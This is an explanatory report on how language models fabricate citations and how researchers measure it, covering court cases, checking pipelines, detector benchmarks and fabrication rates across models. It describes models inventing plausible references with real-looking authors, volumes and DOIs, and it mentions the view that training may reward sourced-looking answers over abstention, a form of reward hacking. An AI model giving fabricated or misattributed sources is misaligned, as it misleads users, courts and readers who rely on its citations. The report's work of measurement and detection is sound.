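# Fabricated citations in language model outputs: measurement and causes

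## What a fabricated citation is and how models come to write one

A fabricated citation refers to a work, court case or legal provision that does not exist. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write them alongside correct ones. Researchers have counted fabricated citations since 2023, and newer models produce fewer but still produce some. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models to fill in a missing reference in passages from biomedical papers, and all 26 fabricated some of their answers.

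### Two invented citations, field by field

Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a feature in *Nature*, annotate a psychology reference that a model wrote during a 2025 study. In a New York lawsuit against the airline Avianca, the passenger's lawyers cited a court decision that ChatGPT had made up. Judge Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, looked up what actually appears at the locations given for it. American lawyers locate a decision by the volume, name and page of a printed series called a reporter. In these citations, "F.3d" means the third series of the Federal Reporter, and "11th Cir." means the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

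| Field | What the model wrote | What a check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Schleider, Abel and Weisz | Real researchers who have published together; the first works on single-session interventions for teenagers |
| Title | "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions" | No such article, though the authors' real titles share some of the words |
| Journal and year | *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, 2022 | A real journal |
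| Volume and pages | 18, 351–378 | The right volume for 2022, and a plausible page range |
| Identifier (DOI) | 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-… | Leads to no publication, but begins as the journal's real DOIs do |
| Case name | Varghese v. China Southern Airlines | No party of that name before the court since its electronic records began in 2010 |
| Volume, reporter, page | 925 F.3d 1339 | A page inside a different case, which begins at 1291 |
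| Court and year | 11th Cir. 2019 | The real case is from 2019 too, but from the D.C. Circuit |
| Docket number | 18-13694 | Belongs to George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General |

Almost every part of a fabricated citation is either real or in the correct format. A citation has fixed fields in a fixed order, and many fields take their value from a short list or follow from another field. For example, a GPT-4 reference in *Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles* gives a nonexistent *BMJ* paper the article number j2449 and a DOI with the matching ending "bmj.j2449". Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, found that only 2% of the fabricated articles in their sample named an invented journal. They also found the same kinds of formatting errors, mostly incorrect capitalization in titles, in real and fabricated references,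 so these errors don't help distinguish the two.

Arbitrary details, such as the starting page and the last digits of the DOI, tie a reference to one particular work. No rule generates these numbers, so a reader cannot spot a false one without looking it up. The reader also has to compare titles, because a fabricated reference can include a working DOI. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, checked the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o had attached to fabricated references. Twelve were dead, and 21 opened a real article on an unrelated subject.

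### How a model writes a reference

A language model composes text in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or groups of digits. Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, explains the principle to lawyers: the model predicts how likely a token is, given the text around it. In use, a cycle runs. The model takes in everything written so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, either the likeliest or by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and starts again. The probability of a whole reference is therefore a product:

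P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor measures how well one token fits the tokens before it. No factor measures whether the finished reference exists.

Suppose the model has written the psychology reference as far as the journal's name. The volume comes next, and "18" is easy to predict if the training text often pairs that journal's 2022 articles with that volume. The starting page is harder to predict because nothing earlier in the reference narrows it down much. The model may assign nearly all the probability to one number if the article is real and much cited, but if the article does not exist, the probability is spread over many numbers. The software still picks one, and it looks the same in the finished reference as a remembered number would.

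The model's weights, the billions of numbers (also called parameters) that turn the input into those probabilities, determine whether one probability dominates. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that developers train a model on large amounts of data, and that the model learns its own strategies during training. At each position in the training text, the training program automatically adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. A reference that appears in thousands of documents leads to thousands of these adjustments, until its first few words make the rest nearly certain. Facts are stored in the weights in this sense, rather than in an internal list of references that the model can consult, and Mik calls what a model holds in this way "parametric knowledge".

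Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, propose an explanation for how such storage fails. A model has to store more facts than it has separate dimensions, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another during recall. Recall works when the signal is stronger than this interference. The signal grows with how often the training text covers a topic, and the interference shrinks as models get larger. When the signal is far weaker than the interference, models produce what Smith and colleagues call "template fabrications" rather than blurred memories.

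A language model reproduces a string exactly wherever its weights make each next token close to certain, and improvises where they do not. Walters and Wilder argued in 2023 that if ChatGPT only predicted words, all its citations ought to be wrong, so perhaps the software tries to recognise bibliographic data and copy it exactly. That inference is unnecessary, because prediction alone can produce correct citations.

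The difference shows from outside when someone repeats the request. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) put the same prompts to several models, three times each. Of the citations that a model gave in only one of its three runs, 28.6% matched a real publication; of those that recurred, 88.9% did. Agreement between models was more telling still, with 16.5% of titles real when a single model gave them and 95.6% when three or more did. (With the random draw switched off, a model tends to repeat its inventions too, so recurrence within one model is then much weaker evidence.)

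A model may also remember only parts of a real citation. The fake Varghese opinion cites other cases, and Castel (2023), in *Order to Show Cause*, lists four that do not exist. The reporter locations given for all four contain real decisions or orders of the Eleventh Circuit, the court named in the false citations. The Federal Reporter prints decisions from every federal appeals court, so four matches are hard to attribute to chance. The model's weights probably held some trace of the real citations, and the model attached the wrong case names to them. Castel's later order adds a fifth example with the right year but the wrong court, so the trace was incomplete at best.

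So far this describes a base model, one that has only learned to predict text. Give it a page that ends with the word "References" and it will carry on with references, because that is what follows in such documents. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compares models at the usual stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example answers.
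- Preference optimisation makes answers of the kind that judges prefer more probable.
- Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts and strengthens whatever scores well.

An assistant still writes one token at a time after post-training. Post-training changes the probabilities of those tokens, and therefore how likely the assistant is to answer a request for a source with a citation rather than an apology.

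### Closed-book, open-book and retrieval

How often a model fabricates citations depends heavily on the material it is given, and experimenters use three conditions. One question can illustrate all three. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) wrote a set of exercises on Canadian federal law, one of which concerns an embassy that bought a house in Ottawa for visiting staff. In simplified form, the question is whether a foreign state may buy a home in Canada for its diplomats, and which provision settles the matter. It may, under section 4(4) of the Prohibition on the Purchase of Residential Property by Non-Canadians Act, which exempts purchases for diplomatic or consular purposes.

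In the closed-book condition, the model receives only the question. A correct answer suggests that the model recalled the provision, but subsection numbers are small, so it could guess "4(4)" by luck. Xu and colleagues apply a much stricter test by checking quoted wording against the statute. A wrong answer shows that the model failed to recall the provision and wrote an answer anyway.

In the open-book condition, the prompt contains the text of the Act as well as the question. If the model cites a section that the Act does not have, the error comes from how the model used the text it was given. A correct answer is only weak evidence that the model remembers the Act. The condition is also easier than ordinary use, because the experimenter has already found the right statute.

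With retrieval, the model gets the question and the system has to find the relevant law by searching a database before or while it answers. The search may return a different Act, or the right Act without section 4, or it may return the right passage and the model may fail to use it. A single accuracy figure combines the quality of the search with the model's use of the results, and separating them requires a record of what the search returned. Xu and colleagues ran closed-book and open-book versions of their test, but not one with retrieval.

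Sun and Peng (2026) varied retrieval in *MagTrace*. They asked one model, Claude Sonnet 5, for the magnetic order of 18 materials, which is the pattern of directions in which a material's magnetic moments point. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines correctness and detail with the soundness of the citations, the model scored 0.548 from memory, 0.676 with the abstracts from one literature search, and 0.839 as an agent that could search repeatedly and read full papers. With the single search, it usually named the right kind of order, but in 85% of its orders it left out the propagation vector, which describes how the pattern repeats through the crystal. Abstracts may seldom give that detail, in which case the 
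limitation was in the search rather than the model's reading. The experiment cannot settle this because it had no condition in which the model was given the right papers, and the agent's score does not separate the effects of better searching and fuller reading.

### Fabrication, metadata errors and misgrounded citations

A citation can be wrong without being fabricated. In tests by Topaz and colleagues, one model gave the exact title of a published study of cardiovascular fat tissue, but with the PubMed number (an index number for biomedical papers) of an article on orthodontics. This is a metadata error, meaning that the work exists but a detail of the citation is false. People make these errors too. Castel's two orders cite the real case at 925 F.3d 1291 once as A.D. v. Azar and once as J.D. v. Azar, and a reader can find it either way from the volume and page.

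These errors can be extensive in model outputs. Topaz and colleagues examined references that named a real paper and had a working identifier, and found that only 51.7% of those they could assess had a correct author list. Typically, the model got the first author right and invented the rest. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which covers computer science topics, also found that authors were the least accurate field in every model it tested. By contrast, *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) identifies the DOI as the worst field in its summary of earlier work. Linardon and colleagues likewise found that 38% of the DOIs on real references in their sample were wrong, compared with 15% of the author lists. Topaz and colleagues could hardly have found this pattern, because they excluded every reference without a working identifier before checking the authors.

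Studies differ on how many details a citation can get wrong before it no longer counts as a citation of the real work. Some citations can't be verified because the checker can neither find the source nor rule out that it exists. Naddaf and Quill mention, for example, articles attributed to regional journals in languages other than English.

A misgrounded citation names a real source, perhaps with every detail correct, that does not support the claim attached to it. Avianca's lawyers encountered both fabricated and misgrounded citations in the same brief. They could not find most of the cases it cited, and they told the court that the few they did find did not support the propositions in question. Checking that a source exists does not catch misgrounded citations, so Sun and Peng counted them separately from fabricated ones. When their model answered from memory, it gave titles that led to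 no indexed paper for 25% of the orders they could check. Where the cited paper existed and had an abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim in 17% of citations, compared with 7% for the searching agent.

### Three views of the cause

Researchers explain fabrication in three main ways. On the memory view, which Naboulsi calls the dominant one, the model has not stored the reference, so it writes the most plausible-looking substitute. On the incentive view, training rewards the model more for an answer that looks sourced than for abstention (admitting that it has no citation to give). On the missing-text view, models fabricate because they have not been given the source, and they will cite correctly once they have the relevant text.

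## How a citation is judged to be fabricated

Choosing between these views takes counts of fabricated citations. A checker can prove that a work exists by finding it, but can only fail to find a work that does not. Every verdict of fabrication therefore combines an unsuccessful search with a rule about how closely a real work has to match before it counts as the one cited. Studies differ on both, so the same reference list can produce quite different rates. (The wider term "hallucination" is looser still. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, point out that researchers have no settled definition of it, and their own definition also covers confident statements that give no source.)

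### The checking pipeline

Automated checkers follow much the same steps. A program first finds each citation in the text and splits it into fields such as title, authors, year and identifier. Naboulsi used a language model for this step and extracted 40,840 citations from 43,200 answers.

Extraction errors look like fabrications, because a title with half a journal name attached matches nothing. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reports that 939 of 5,514 citations (17%) in survey papers about AI had no match. It attributes 78.5% of those failures to parsing and 16.4% to dead links, which leaves 5.1%, about 48 citations, as "ghosts". This division is rough, because any failure with a similarity score of at least 25% counts as a parsing error, and an invented title that shares words with a real one could easily score that high.

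Next, the program normalises the text by removing differences in capital letters and punctuation, and searches for the title in one or more indexes. Crossref holds the records that publishers deposit when they register a DOI, OpenAlex is an open catalogue of research in all fields, and PubMed covers biomedicine. None of them covers American case law, so a court decision missing from all three may still be real. Naboulsi looked up decisions in CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions. CourtListener has gaps too, so Naboulsi recorded unmatched cases as unverifiable rather than fabricated.

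The search returns similar titles, and the program scores each one against the title in the citation. Topaz and colleagues used a standard function in the Python programming language:

ratio = 2M / T

M is the number of characters in the stretches of text that appear in the same order in both titles, and T is the total number of characters in the two titles. Identical titles score 1. Two titles of 100 characters each, with 90 in common, score 180/200 = 0.90, the lowest score that Topaz and colleagues accepted for a candidate match.

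A similarity score based on characters does not distinguish a typing error from a change of subject. For example, the invented titles "Aspirin for the prevention of stroke in men" and "Aspirin for the prevention of stroke in women" score 0.98 but would belong to different papers. Topaz and colleagues therefore reviewed every candidate by hand. Their review could not identify a real paper if the model had heavily reworded its title, because such a title scores below 0.90 and never becomes a candidate.

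The program also looks up the DOI or PubMed number and compares the work it finds with the cited title. The psychology reference described earlier would fail both checks. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) proposes similar checks for student dissertations. It recommends that a person look at every reference that fails, because real references can also fail when the indexes have gaps or the formatting is odd.

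### Four categories

Topaz and colleagues sorted each response into one of four categories:

- **Verifiable:** the title matches a real paper, and at least one identifier leads to that paper.
- **Partial match:** the title matches a real paper, but no identifier leads to it.
- **Fabricated:** the title matches no paper in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar.
- **Declined:** the model refused to supply a reference.

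Whether a reference counts as fabricated depends only on its title. When Topaz and colleagues accepted only PubMed numbers as identifiers, the verifiable share of responses fell from 30.9% to 18.0%, but the fabricated share stayed at 55.4%. The journal, year and authors matter only for a stricter measure, under which a verifiable reference must have all three right to be correct in every field. The authors the model lists must match the start of the real list, in order, and "et al." may stand for the rest.

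This scheme has no category for unverifiable citations, so a real work missing from all four indexes counts as fabricated. Such errors were probably rare here, because the pipeline found 548 real works from outside biomedicine through OpenAlex. They would be a bigger concern with the regional journals that Naddaf and Quill mention.

Another way to deal with gaps in the indexes is to estimate fabrication across a whole literature instead of judging each reference. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a large audit that counted references whose titles had no match in the indexes and measured how much their share had risen since before language models. The indexes were missing real works in the earlier years too, so the comparison corrects for these gaps as long as the indexes' coverage of the literature has not changed. The method cannot show whether a particular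 reference is fake.

### The same citations under three rules

Naboulsi counts a citation as real if its details, taken together, still identify one real work. A citation with the wrong year or journal has a metadata error but still counts as real. A real title listed with another paper's authors counts as fabricated, because no work has both that title and those authors. A DOI that doesn't resolve is an error if the rest of the reference is sound, but a DOI that leads to a different paper makes the citation a fabrication.

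Courts need a narrower definition because they decide whether to punish someone. In Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty (2026), Gabriel Gorenstein, a federal magistrate judge in New York, imposed a $2,500 sanction on a lawyer whose two briefs cited nonexistent cases. His definition of "fabricated", quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, covers cases that nobody could find by name, and cases that were not at the stated location and had nothing to do with the lawyer's point. He excluded cases that exist and support the point but appear at a different volume or page. He also excluded citations that were correct except for the case name, and cases on the right topic whose holding (what the court decided) the lawyer had completely mischaracterised.

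The table shows how the same flawed citations are judged under each of the three rules. For court decisions, the case name counts as the title, and the volume and page count as the identifier.

| Flawed citation | Topaz and colleagues | Naboulsi | Jimenez-Fogarty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real work, wrong year | Verifiable, with an error | Real | Set aside as a typographical error |
| Real work, dead identifier | Partial match | Real | Set aside if the case supports the point |
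| Real title or case name, identifier of another work | Partial match | Fabricated | Set aside if the named case supports the point |
| Real title and identifier, authors of another paper | Verifiable, with an error | Fabricated | No equivalent |
| Right volume and page, wrong case name | Fabricated, or a partial match if another case has that name | Fabricated | Set aside |
| Correct citation, misstated holding | Verifiable | Real | Set aside |
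| No such title or case name | Fabricated | Fabricated | Fabricated |

Under all three rules, a wholly invented work is a fabrication, and a wrong year or a misstated holding is not. The rules differ on citations that combine parts of different real works, and many language model errors are of this kind. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, count a case citation as hallucinated if the name does not match the volume and page. One of their examples is "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", because the case at that location is Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co. Gorenstein's rule would take more work to apply, because someone would have to look for a decision called In re Grand Jury Subpoenas and read whatever turned up to see if it supported the lawyer's point.

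The choice of rule can change a count by more than half. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, identified 30 hallucinated references. Thirteen matched no publication, and 17 paired a real title with false authors, venues or years. Topaz and colleagues' rule would count only the 13 as fabricated. Naboulsi's could give any number from 13 to 30, depending on which details were false. Naboulsi's rule also does not settle how to judge a real title followed by a list of people who never wrote a paper together. If the first author is right and the rest are invented, the citation would more likely be judged real, because the title, the first author's surname, the year and the journal all match.

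### Quotations from statutes

For statutes, as noted earlier, Xu and colleagues check a model's quotations against the wording of the Act. A simple search for the whole quotation would reject many legitimate ones, because lawyers often quote the opening of a provision and then skip to the relevant item. In the embassy exercise, for instance, the model quoted the start of the definition of "non-Canadian" and jumped to item (b), which concerns foreign corporations. Xu and colleagues allowed for this with six tiers:

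- **Exact:** the quotation appears in the Act character for character.
- **Normalised:** it appears once the program ignores spacing and bold or italic type.
- **Cleaned:** it appears once the program also removes quotation marks, section notes and closing punctuation.
- **Assembled:** it joins separate fragments, each of which appears in the Act word for word.
- **Partial:** at least half of the fragments appear.
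- **Unsupported:** it passes none of these tests.

They discarded any exercise that contained a partial or unsupported quotation. When they later tested models, they counted exact and normalised quotations as "verbatim". The "grounded" rate also included cleaned and assembled quotations.

A grounded quotation can still mislead. An assembled quotation may leave out an exception that came between two of its fragments, and a model may draw the wrong conclusion even from a perfect quotation. Xu and colleagues therefore had another language model grade the reasoning in a sample of the exercises. For section numbers, they compared the sections a model cited with those in a reference answer written by another model. Citing a relevant section that the reference answer omits therefore counts against the model being tested.

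### The total behind a rate

Even when two studies agree on which citations are fabricated, they may divide by different totals. Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated references in 10.2% of its responses in Topaz and colleagues' test, the lowest rate of the 26 models. It also declined to answer in 52.1% of them. It therefore gave a reference in only 47.9% of responses, and the rate among those is:

10.2 / (100 − 52.1) = 10.2 / 47.9 = 21.3%

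Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated a reference in 13.0% of its responses and declined fewer than 3% of requests, so at most 13.4% of the references it gave were fabricated. Opus 4.8 has a lower rate than Sonnet 4.5 if refusals count in the total (10.2%), but a higher rate if they do not (21.3%). The first figure estimates how many false references a user will get from a hundred requests, and the second estimates how likely a given reference from Opus 4.8 is to be false. Neither figure shows how Opus 4.8 would have done on the requests it declined, which may well have been the harder ones.

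The fabrication rate also depends on whether answers without citations are counted. After corrections, Naboulsi found 14,378 answers with at least one fabricated citation, which is 56.3% of the answers that cited anything but 33.6% of all answers in the analysis. Naboulsi used all answers as the denominator so that a model gets credit for citing nothing when it has nothing to cite.

A rate per citation is different again. If each citation has probability p of being fabricated, independently of the others, an answer with n citations contains at least one fabrication with probability:

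1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each citation has an independent 5% chance of being fabricated, an answer with ten citations has about a 40% chance of containing at least one fabrication. A model that cites more sources per answer can therefore have a higher share of answers with fabrications, even if its citations are no less accurate.

Fabricated references cluster within papers. Topaz and colleagues mention a published paper on urinary-diversion surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. If it were one of 100 papers with 30 references each, and the other 99 had no fabricated references, 0.6% of references would be fabricated and 1% of papers would contain a fabrication. If the 18 fabricated references were instead spread over 18 papers, the rate per reference would still be 0.6%, but 18% of papers would be affected. If an audit reports only one of these rates, readers can't tell whether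 a few authors are copying whole lists from a model or many authors are letting single fabricated references through.

### How often the checkers are wrong

Naboulsi labelled a pilot sample of 50 citations by hand to test a checking pipeline. The pipeline's database lookup alone agreed with those labels only 46% of the time. In the main study, the lookup classed 21.7% of citations as real, 42.9% as fabricated and 35.4% as unverifiable. Even if every "real" and "fabricated" label were right, the share of fabrications could be from 42.9%, if all the unverifiable citations were real, to 78.3%, if none were. Excluding the unverifiable citations from the total gives a share of 66.4%.

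Unverifiable citations were most common in answers to legal questions. In the pilot, 64% to 91% of these answers, depending on the prompt, contained only unverifiable citations and were therefore excluded from the analysis.

To settle these cases, Naboulsi added a judge model, a language model that can search the web and open pages. The judge checked one citation at a time, using up to three searches, and returned a verdict of real, fabricated or unverifiable with a short justification. Its instructions allowed a verdict of "fabricated" only when there was positive evidence that the work does not exist or that the details point to a different one. The judge examined the 31,980 citations that the lookup had not confirmed as real, and when it could not decide, the lookup's label stood. With the judge, only about 2% to 5% of legal answers dropped out.

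The combined pipeline agreed with Naboulsi's labels on 96% of the pilot sample, but 88% of those citations were real, so a checker that labelled every citation real would have scored 88%. Naboulsi therefore labelled another 150 citations from the main study, with many more fabrications among them. The pipeline was right on 71.9% of these after weighting, compared with 54.6% for a checker that labelled every citation real. It identified 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it labelled fabricated were fabricated.

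Most of the judge's errors were real citations that it labeled fabricated. Its "fabricated" verdicts were correct in 48 of 60 cases, while its "real" verdicts, which overruled the lookup, were correct in 43 of 45. The lookup made the opposite error. Of 20 citations that it had confirmed as real, and that the judge had therefore not checked, eight were fabricated. In response, Naboulsi sent 6,852 of the confirmed citations to the judge, which reclassified 26.8% of them as fabricated. This raised the share of citing answers with a fabrication from 50.6% to the 56.3% given above.

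Legal citations are a partial exception to the pattern of false alarms. Without access to CourtListener, the judge decided nearly half of them after a single lookup and called 90% of those real. One web search can easily confirm that a case of that name exists without showing that the volume and page are right. Under Naboulsi's rule, a real case name with another case's volume and page is a fabrication, so the fabrication rates for legal citations may be too low.

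The judge also began calling more citations fabricated partway through the study. The share rose from 37% to 49% after its first 16,500 verdicts, although the mix of citations stayed almost the same. The judge also searched less for a while, but the share did not fall back when its searching recovered. Naboulsi could not explain the shift, and ran four tests of whether it had affected some prompts or models more than others. Three found no sign of this. The fourth did, for prompts that invited the model to admit uncertainty, which produced few citations.

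Naboulsi did all the hand labeling alone, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. The pipeline's errors are large enough to make the absolute rates uncertain by many percentage points. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable, as long as the pipeline makes similar errors in each.

### Benchmarks for detectors

Planting errors in a benchmark deliberately can avoid some of this uncertainty. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and altered citations in half of them. They planted five kinds of error: a nonexistent citation, a case name that belongs to a different case, a wrong page within the right case, a misquotation, and a misstated holding. They also added 300 model-written summaries of holdings, which they checked by hand. About a quarter of the benchmark's 4,499 citations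 contain an error.

They tested most models twice, once with only the excerpt and once as an agent that could search legal databases and the web for up to 30 steps. Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct, recall is the share of errors it finds, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Detector | Precision with search | Recall with search | F1 with search | Recall without search |
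|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | 65.0% | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.1% | 55.1% | 30.5% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 41.1% | 18.6% | 35.1% |

Search raised recall for every model that Liu and colleagues tested with and without it. GPT-5 found the most errors, but about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. It ran in its own software, while the other models shared a framework, so the software may account for some of the difference.

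Many false alarms came from gaps in the databases. The test set included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinated, while GPT-5 more often searched elsewhere and flagged 25.0%. Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to catch, and even GPT-5 found only 52.8% of them. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. For many cases, page numbers are available only from the subscription services Westlaw and LexisNexis. A few of the false alarms may have been justified, because the agents also found more than ten real citation errors in the original briefs.

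All the search agents except Qwen3-8B found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. These results may overstate their ability, because Liu and colleagues created nonexistent citations by changing the volume, series or page to implausible values, whereas models usually invent plausible ones. Precision would probably also be lower in ordinary use, where fewer citations are wrong. For example, if a detector catches 84% of fabrications and wrongly flags 10% of genuine citations, 74% of its flags are correct when a quarter of citations are fabricated, but only 15% are correct when 2% are fabricated.

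*CiteAudit* (2026) offers an open benchmark for academic references because many existing checkers are proprietary and outsiders cannot reproduce their results. The benchmark combines fake citations reported on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions and their reviews, with references that the researchers altered. It contains 6,475 real and 2,967 fabricated citations, according to *MuninAI* (2026).

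In *CiteAudit*, detectors give only a yes-or-no verdict. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) uses three classes and also records which field is wrong, because a false title and a false DOI need different corrections. It tests detectors on 2,450 synthetic citations and 957 from real submissions, so the test covers errors that models actually make as well as planted ones. Most of the real citations come from papers that ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, rejected without review for fabricated references.

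### Trap questions

Experimenters can also ask trap questions, which rest on a false premise and have no correct citation. A trap might ask for the decision in a lawsuit that never took place. The right response is to say that no such source can be identified, and a model that supplies the requested citation has fabricated it. Naboulsi's 900 questions include 300 traps, divided equally among US federal case law, academic papers and medicine.

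The builder has to make sure that an invented work does not actually exist. Naboulsi ran two checks on every candidate. The first compared its title with those in Crossref, OpenAlex, PubMed and CourtListener, allowing up to three single-character edits, and rejected the candidate if there was even a partial match. The invented aspirin titles above differ by two edits, so if one were real, the other could not be used as a trap.

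The second check looked for works that say the same thing in other words. A model called SPECTER turns a paper into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that papers on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b measures how similar they are:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors equals 1 when their directions are identical. Naboulsi compared each candidate with the top five results of a title search and rejected it if any cosine was 0.85 or higher. On 30 pairs of known near-duplicates, the lowest cosine was 0.912, so the threshold rejected them all. It also rejected three of six pairs of papers that were related but different. Such errors are safer than letting a real work through, because the builder only loses a usable trap.

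Both checks depend on how complete the indexes are, and Naboulsi left out state courts because CourtListener's coverage of them is too patchy. Still, the evidence that a trap citation doesn't exist is stronger than it is for a model's citation. A model's citation may be a half-remembered real work, but the builder made up the trap and only has to rule out a coincidental match with a real work.

Answers to traps still need checking, because a model may respond with a real paper on a related subject. That citation is misgrounded rather than fabricated. Naboulsi's judge checked only whether the cited work exists, so it would have passed such an answer as real.

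## The view that models invent what they have not memorised

On the memory view, a model writes a false citation when it can't recall a real one that fits the request. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is smaller than 120,523 without having seen the two compared, to use an example from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). But a paper's authors and starting page are arbitrary facts that can't be worked out from a rule, so recall depends on how often the training text repeated them. When recall fails, the model fills the citation format with likely names and numbers.

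If this view is right, a model should fabricate less when the relevant literature is well known, and more when it is obscure or was published shortly before training ended. Larger models, which can store more, should fabricate less than smaller ones from the same developer. Within a single reference, the title and first author should be more reliable than the page numbers, because people mention a paper's title or first author in many contexts but give its page numbers only in reference lists.

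The view also predicts that invented references will contain pieces of real ones, as the two examined earlier do. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, describes another from GPT-4.1, a reference to a nonexistent marketing paper that combined a real journal, the opening words of a real title and the surnames of two researchers who had published together. But a model writes likely tokens whatever causes it to fabricate, so the other two views would also predict such mixtures, and the way fabrication rates vary is a better test.

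### Closed-book rates since 2023

In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics typical of first-year assignments at American colleges, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its 222 references, and GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its 414. Both models fabricated a smaller share of books than of articles (23% of books for GPT-3.5 and 8% for GPT-4), which makes sense if people mention books more widely. Both models invented 70% of the book chapters they cited, though they cited only 33 in all.

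*High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) found that 47% of 115 GPT-3.5 references were fabricated and only 7% were both real and accurate. The fabrication rate was 66% in generated papers about healthcare disparities, 36% in those about prevention and 34% in those about "recent advances". The last figure doesn't fit the prediction about recent literature, but it comes from only 35 references, and GPT-3.5 could cite papers several years old as recent.

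Topaz and colleagues published the broadest test so far in September 2026. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers in ten fields, replaced one reference in each with a placeholder, and asked 26 models for the complete missing reference, including a PubMed number or DOI. The models came from eight developers, were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and could not search the web. Repeated runs with two versions of the prompt gave 24,518 usable responses.

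Of these responses, 55.4% were fabricated (95% confidence interval 50.2% to 60.5%). A further 30.9% named a real paper with a working identifier, 12.0% named a real paper without a working identifier, and 1.7% were refusals. The fabrication rate for the five models released in 2026 was 35.3%. Rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined about half the requests, to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. No model got every field right in more than 54.6% of its responses.

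The lower rate for 2026 models fits the memory view without singling it out. Newer models have later training data, but they are also more capable and have been through different post-training. Comparisons between models of different sizes from one developer are somewhat cleaner, because such models probably share much of their training data. This table gives the share of responses that named a real paper with a working identifier:

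| Developer | Smaller model | Share | Larger model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout | 2.2% | Llama 4 Maverick | 36.5% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.9% | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 12.9% |

Wherever Topaz and colleagues had models of different sizes from the same developer, the smallest did worst. Larger models also do better on closed-book questions about other obscure facts. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions about facts found in rarely used web pages. The 2-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 failed on 81.35% of them, and the 397-billion-parameter version failed on 8.50%. The questions were not about citations, so the results suggest that size improves memory for rare facts in general.

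The errors in author lists also look like the result of partial memory. When a model identified a real paper but got its author list wrong, it typically named the first author correctly and made up the others. Texts that discuss a paper often cite it as "Smith et al.", so the first author's name appears far more often in training data than the other names. Models that identify real papers equally often can still differ widely in how accurately they list the authors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave real papers with working identifiers about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but the author lists were right in 78.7% of those papers for Opus and only 28.7% for Sonnet.

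Some of that gap may come from habits of abbreviation. A model could get full marks on authorship by giving the first author followed by "et al." Poor memory explains why Sonnet 4.5 couldn't recall the coauthors, but not why it wrote names anyway when it could have used "et al."

Models might also have been repeating false references from their training data. Of the 69 references that Topaz and colleagues removed, 50 were fabrications they had already found in published papers, so they could compare these with the models' new fabrications. The titles had an average similarity of only 0.34, and almost none of the identifiers matched. Copying therefore explains little here, although many of the published fabrications may have appeared too late to be in the models' training data.

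### Why audits disagree about the rates

M. Z. Naser's audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten small and medium-sized commercial models on 101 topics in four fields. The prompts asked for at least eight papers on a topic and told the model to cite only papers it was confident existed. The share of each model's citations that were fabricated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

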